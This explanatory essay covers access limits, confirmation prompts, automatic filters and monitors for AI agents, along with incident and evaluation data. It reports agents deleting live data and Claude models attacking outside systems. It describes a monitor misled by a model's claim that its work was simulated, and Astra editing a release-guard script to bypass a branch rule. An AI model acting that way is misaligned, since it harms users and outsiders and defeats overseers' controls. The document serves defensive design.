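Limits on access reduce harm in two main ways. Some stop a mistaken tool call before it runs, which lowers $p$, the probability that an action causes harm. Others restrict what the call can damage, which lowers $c$, the average severity of that harm. Limits on damage seem more dependable because they work even if nobody recognises the mistake.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the standard statement of least privilege, the rule that programs and users should have only the permissions they need, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They meant it to guard against accidents as well as attacks, and wrote that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". A program without permission to delete a file can't delete it, whether the attempt results from a bug, malice or a vague instruction.

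Engineers combine least privilege with several other limits:

| Limit | How it works | Lowers | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent's account and credentials cover only what the task needs | $c$ | The agent gets stuck if someone misjudged what it needs |
| Separate test copies | The agent works on a copy, and a person or a fixed release process updates the live system | $c$ | Someone has to maintain the copy, and some faults appear only on the live system |
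| Network isolation | The sandbox blocks every connection that isn't on a list | $c$, especially for third parties | No web searches, downloads or online services unless someone lists them |
| Confirmation | The agent asks the user before a high-stakes action | $p$ | The agent waits, so the user has to stay nearby |
| Automatic screening | A separate program reviews each risky call and can block it | $p$ | It sometimes blocks harmless calls |
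| Spending and rate limits | The software stops the agent after a set number of dollars, deletions or messages | $N$ and $c$ | Large legitimate jobs stall |
| Backups out of reach | Copies sit under an account that the agent's credentials can't change | $c$ | Storage costs money, and any work since the last backup is still lost |

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. An engineer can list the access a payroll program needs because it does the same thing every month, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Tenten, a site for software developers, recommends starting with read-only access and granting permission for writes, deletions, releases and outside messages separately. It also recommends short-lived credentials, so that a key copied to the wrong place soon stops working.

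Test copies protect the live system only if the agent has no credential for the live system. The developer whose agent emptied 22 tables in July 2026 had connected it directly to the live database. If the agent had only had a password for a test copy, the same command would have emptied the copy or failed.

How well a rate limit works depends on where it is set. Craig's agent deleted about 55,550 files when the job called for about 7,300. A cap of 8,000 would have stopped it after about 15 seconds and saved more than 47,000 of those files. A cap of 1,000 would have stopped it sooner, but it would also have interrupted the job he wanted, and he might well have told the agent to carry on.

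Restoring a backup can't unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again. Backups also need to be kept separate from what they protect, and PocketOS's backups were not.

### One deletion in three set-ups

Take the case from Anthropic's log in which an agent asked to clean up old branches of code tried to delete them from the shared server. Suppose that three of these hold the only copy of a colleague's unfinished work, which would cost $3,000 to redo, and that an agent makes this mistake in one such job in 200. The job could run in three different set-ups:

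- *Full access.* The agent uses the user's own credential, which can change every project the user works on.
- *Scoped access with confirmation.* The credential covers only this project's branches, excluding the main one. The agent has to show the user a list of names and wait for approval.
- *Scoped access with recoverable deletion.* The credential is the same, but the agent doesn't ask. A deleted branch goes to a holding area for 30 days, and the agent can't empty it.

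| Set-up | Worst outcome | Expected loss per job from this mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | The agent deletes whole projects | $15 |
| Scoped, with confirmation | The user approves without reading, and every branch but the main one is gone | $1.50 if users catch 90% of mistakes, $13 if they catch 14% |
| Scoped, recoverable | Nobody misses a branch until the 30 days are over | $0.30 |

The last figure assumes that restoring the branches costs $30 in labor and that one such mistake in 100 goes unnoticed for too long. Recoverable deletion does best even though the agent makes the mistake just as often and nobody checks its work.

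Letting the agent delete branches only on the user's own computer would have prevented it from mistakenly deleting those on the server, but it also couldn't have helped a user who wanted the server branches deleted.

Recoverable deletion has drawbacks too. It keeps data that someone may urgently want gone, such as a customer's private records. It also has no equivalent for many other actions, because a payment or an email usually can't be held for 30 days. For these, the user has to rely more on confirmation and screening.

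### Do agents ask, and do users read?

Confirmation works only if the agent asks at the right moment and the user reads the question. In OpenAI's tests of whether its models ask, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 out of 1 for confirming financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for confirmations in general. If these scores are shares of cases handled correctly, Sol got about one transaction in 50 wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00, 0.98 and 0.94, so the newer model was no better overall.

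OpenAI also gives its deployed models a written policy on when to stop for approval. Its deliberately confusing office tasks show how much the policy changes, depending on the type of harm:

| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
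| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the policy, Sol made about 80% fewer unauthorised transactions but sent only about a third fewer unauthorised messages. This may be because it is easy to see that a purchase needs approval, while a message that reveals too much looks like any other message. The policy helped Astra much less, mainly because Astra made fewer of these mistakes to begin with.

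User approval is a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so even careful users would approve most prompts. But an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers suggests that people miss most of the dangerous ones. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

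The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than a developer with a live database, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it was promoting an automatic alternative. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect if people stop reading.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and describe the work in terms a person can judge. So confirmation probably works best when the software asks for it only on a few important decisions and describes the effect, not just the command.

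Frequent approval prompts also make an agent much less useful. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out, someone who has to approve every edit and command can't start a large task and walk away.

### Automatic screening

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic then made its automatic filter, auto mode, the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. The filter first runs a fast yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. A slower check then reasons about any action the fast one flagged.

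In tests that Anthropic published in March, the fast check alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Adding the slower check reduced that to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from about 7% to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 such actions to test, so the true value of the 17% figure could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

When the filter blocks an agent, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software prompts the user. Anthropic describes a case in which the filter detected that an agent had chosen a role with full administrative control when its task was to set up read-only access to billing records.

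In the experiment with the testers, the filter blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Having people check as well would have raised that only to 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the filter missed. The commands that got past the filter seem to have been hard for people to spot too.

Machine Heart's independent stress test, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, reports that auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios, a much worse result than in Anthropic's experiment. These scenarios were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had permitted, whereas the commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous. Many of the risky changes were file edits, which the filter doesn't review if they are inside the project folder. The two results are compatible because the filter's usual mistake is to misjudge what the user has allowed.

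Data from real use suggest that the filter helps. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, however, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

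OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its agents. Tenten reports that the reviewer cut unintended behaviour in a test of computer use from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. Like the written policy, the reviewer made less difference for the model that was already more careful.

Screening can also raise $N$, the number of actions. Anthropic says business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. If a filter halves the error rate and people hand over 25% more work, expected harm still falls by more than a third. If they hand over twice as much work, expected harm doesn't fall at all. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

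### Which safeguards would have stopped Anthropic's incidents?

To see what its usual safeguards would have done, Anthropic ran them on the records of three of the four incidents in which Claude models attacked outsiders:

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter against hacking requests | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Auto mode, share of actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
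| Monitor that reads the record afterwards | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |

The hacking filter has a perfect score because it blocks all hacking, authorised or not. The exercises' instructions alone would have triggered it. When Anthropic ran it on only the models' actions, it still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each run, and one flag is enough to end a session. It would probably have stopped legitimate runs of the same exercises too, which is why testers switch it off. It would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder, since that involves no hacking.

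Anthropic expects that auto mode would have prevented the harm in two of the three incidents. In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. The filter's instructions permit ordinary exercises, and the research model's attack looked so much like one that the filter let most of it through.

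The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it read the model's chain of thought and treated the claim that everything was simulated as true. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%. In the research model's incident, however, the monitor would probably have found nothing wrong if the model had not eventually written that it was causing harm. Reading an agent's reasoning can therefore help a safeguard detect harm the agent admits to, but it can also lead the safeguard to repeat the agent's mistakes.

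Working network isolation would have prevented all four incidents without anyone having to judge what the agents were doing.

### Wrong settings and advisory labels

A misconfigured limit can be worse than none, because people act as though it works. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment as its only layer of protection. When it searched its recent internal tests, it found no agent that had broken out of a sandbox to reach outside systems. It did find that agents had made use of various misconfigurations, though none had led to outside damage.

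Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos recommends assuming that an agent can reach the whole internet until its containment is shown to work. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he also notes that the Claude models got into real systems through familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords and unprotected pages. The controls that stop human intruders would have stopped the models too.

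Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check the isolation before every evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If a setting failed, a claim would become false and mislead the agent, but an instruction would still apply.

Containing agents well takes work. Anthropic began a security effort in April, before the incidents came to light. It blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems, and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Its product teams paused most new features. A small company that wants an agent to answer customers can't do anything on that scale, so it depends on its suppliers' default settings.

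Users also loosen the limits they are given. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered programs that can run any code, so they permitted almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Saltzer and Schroeder had anticipated this problem in another of their principles, that protection must be easy enough for people to use routinely and correctly.

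A limit can also fail because the agent can change it. In one of OpenAI's simulated sessions, a user asked Astra to release an emergency change from an unreviewed branch. A script allowed releases only from the main branch, so Astra added an exception to the script and tried to release the change. The usual remedy is to keep such rules on a system that the agent doesn't have permission to edit.

Labels on tools offer even weaker protection. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only or destructive, but describes these labels as hints. An agent may ignore them, and a provider may mislabel a tool.

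In October 2026, Kovalenko and Redchych tested whether training could make small models take into account what their tools do. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on examples in which an office assistant with 18 tools proposed each irreversible action and waited for approval. In 498 office tasks, the model made 94 irreversible calls without confirmation before training and none afterward.

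The model then attempted 547 tasks in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. It completed 79% to 83% of them, depending on the training data, up from 74% before. But its unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 to between 24 and 37. In some cases, the model paid a second time when the simulated user objected to the wording of a reply. The same thing happened with three other small models.

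The models had probably learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before irreversible actions in general. Adding labels to the tool descriptions during training reduced the unconfirmed calls only from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger models may generalise better, but the result is a reason to retest an agent whenever someone connects a new tool.

Software outside the model can enforce the same rule more reliably by refusing any call labelled destructive unless the software has a record of the user's approval. This makes the rule a limit rather than advice, but it still depends on the label being right, and no single label is right for a command line, which can run both harmless and destructive commands. If someone can prove that a deletion tool always keeps a copy, that proof would help more.

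### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against building fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They mainly argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and that a system completely free to create and run code could override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. All four worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year.

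The scope of the proposal depends on what "predefined constraints" means. Mitchell and colleagues also give a table of levels, in which the highest is a model that creates and runs new code, as Claude Code and Codex already do every day. By their definition, however, a coding agent inside a working sandbox is not fully autonomous, because the sandbox constrains it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which makes sense only under this narrower definition. By that definition, the proposal amounts to never removing the outer limits, and most security engineers would probably agree with that.

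Developers tend to favour widening access as the evidence improves. OpenAI tells customers that they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment", and cites its tests of whether the model stays within scope. Anthropic goes further in its case for auto mode, implying that removing most human approvals can make an agent safer. If people catch only one dangerous command in seven, requiring their approval gives less control than Mitchell and colleagues suppose. But both companies sell agents, and most of the evidence comes from tests they ran or commissioned.

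In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish an agent's autonomy, which is how far it is designed to work without its user, from its agency, which depends partly on its tools. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised and do no harm, while one with many powerful tools can be quite safe if it asks before each important step. They describe five roles for the user, from operator, who directs everything, to observer, who only watches. They also propose that an independent body certify how autonomously an agent behaves.

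The distinction between autonomy and access weakens the claim that more autonomy means more risk, at least for side effects. An agent that works alone for a week in a sealed sandbox can at worst waste that time. PocketOS's founder was watching the company's agent, but the agent had a credential that let it delete the database.

Mitchell and colleagues' case is strongest for agents that can change their own limits. A good test record is a much stronger reason to drop approval prompts for work that someone can undo than to let an agent edit its own permissions or delete its own backups, because permissions and backups protect against failures that the tests missed.
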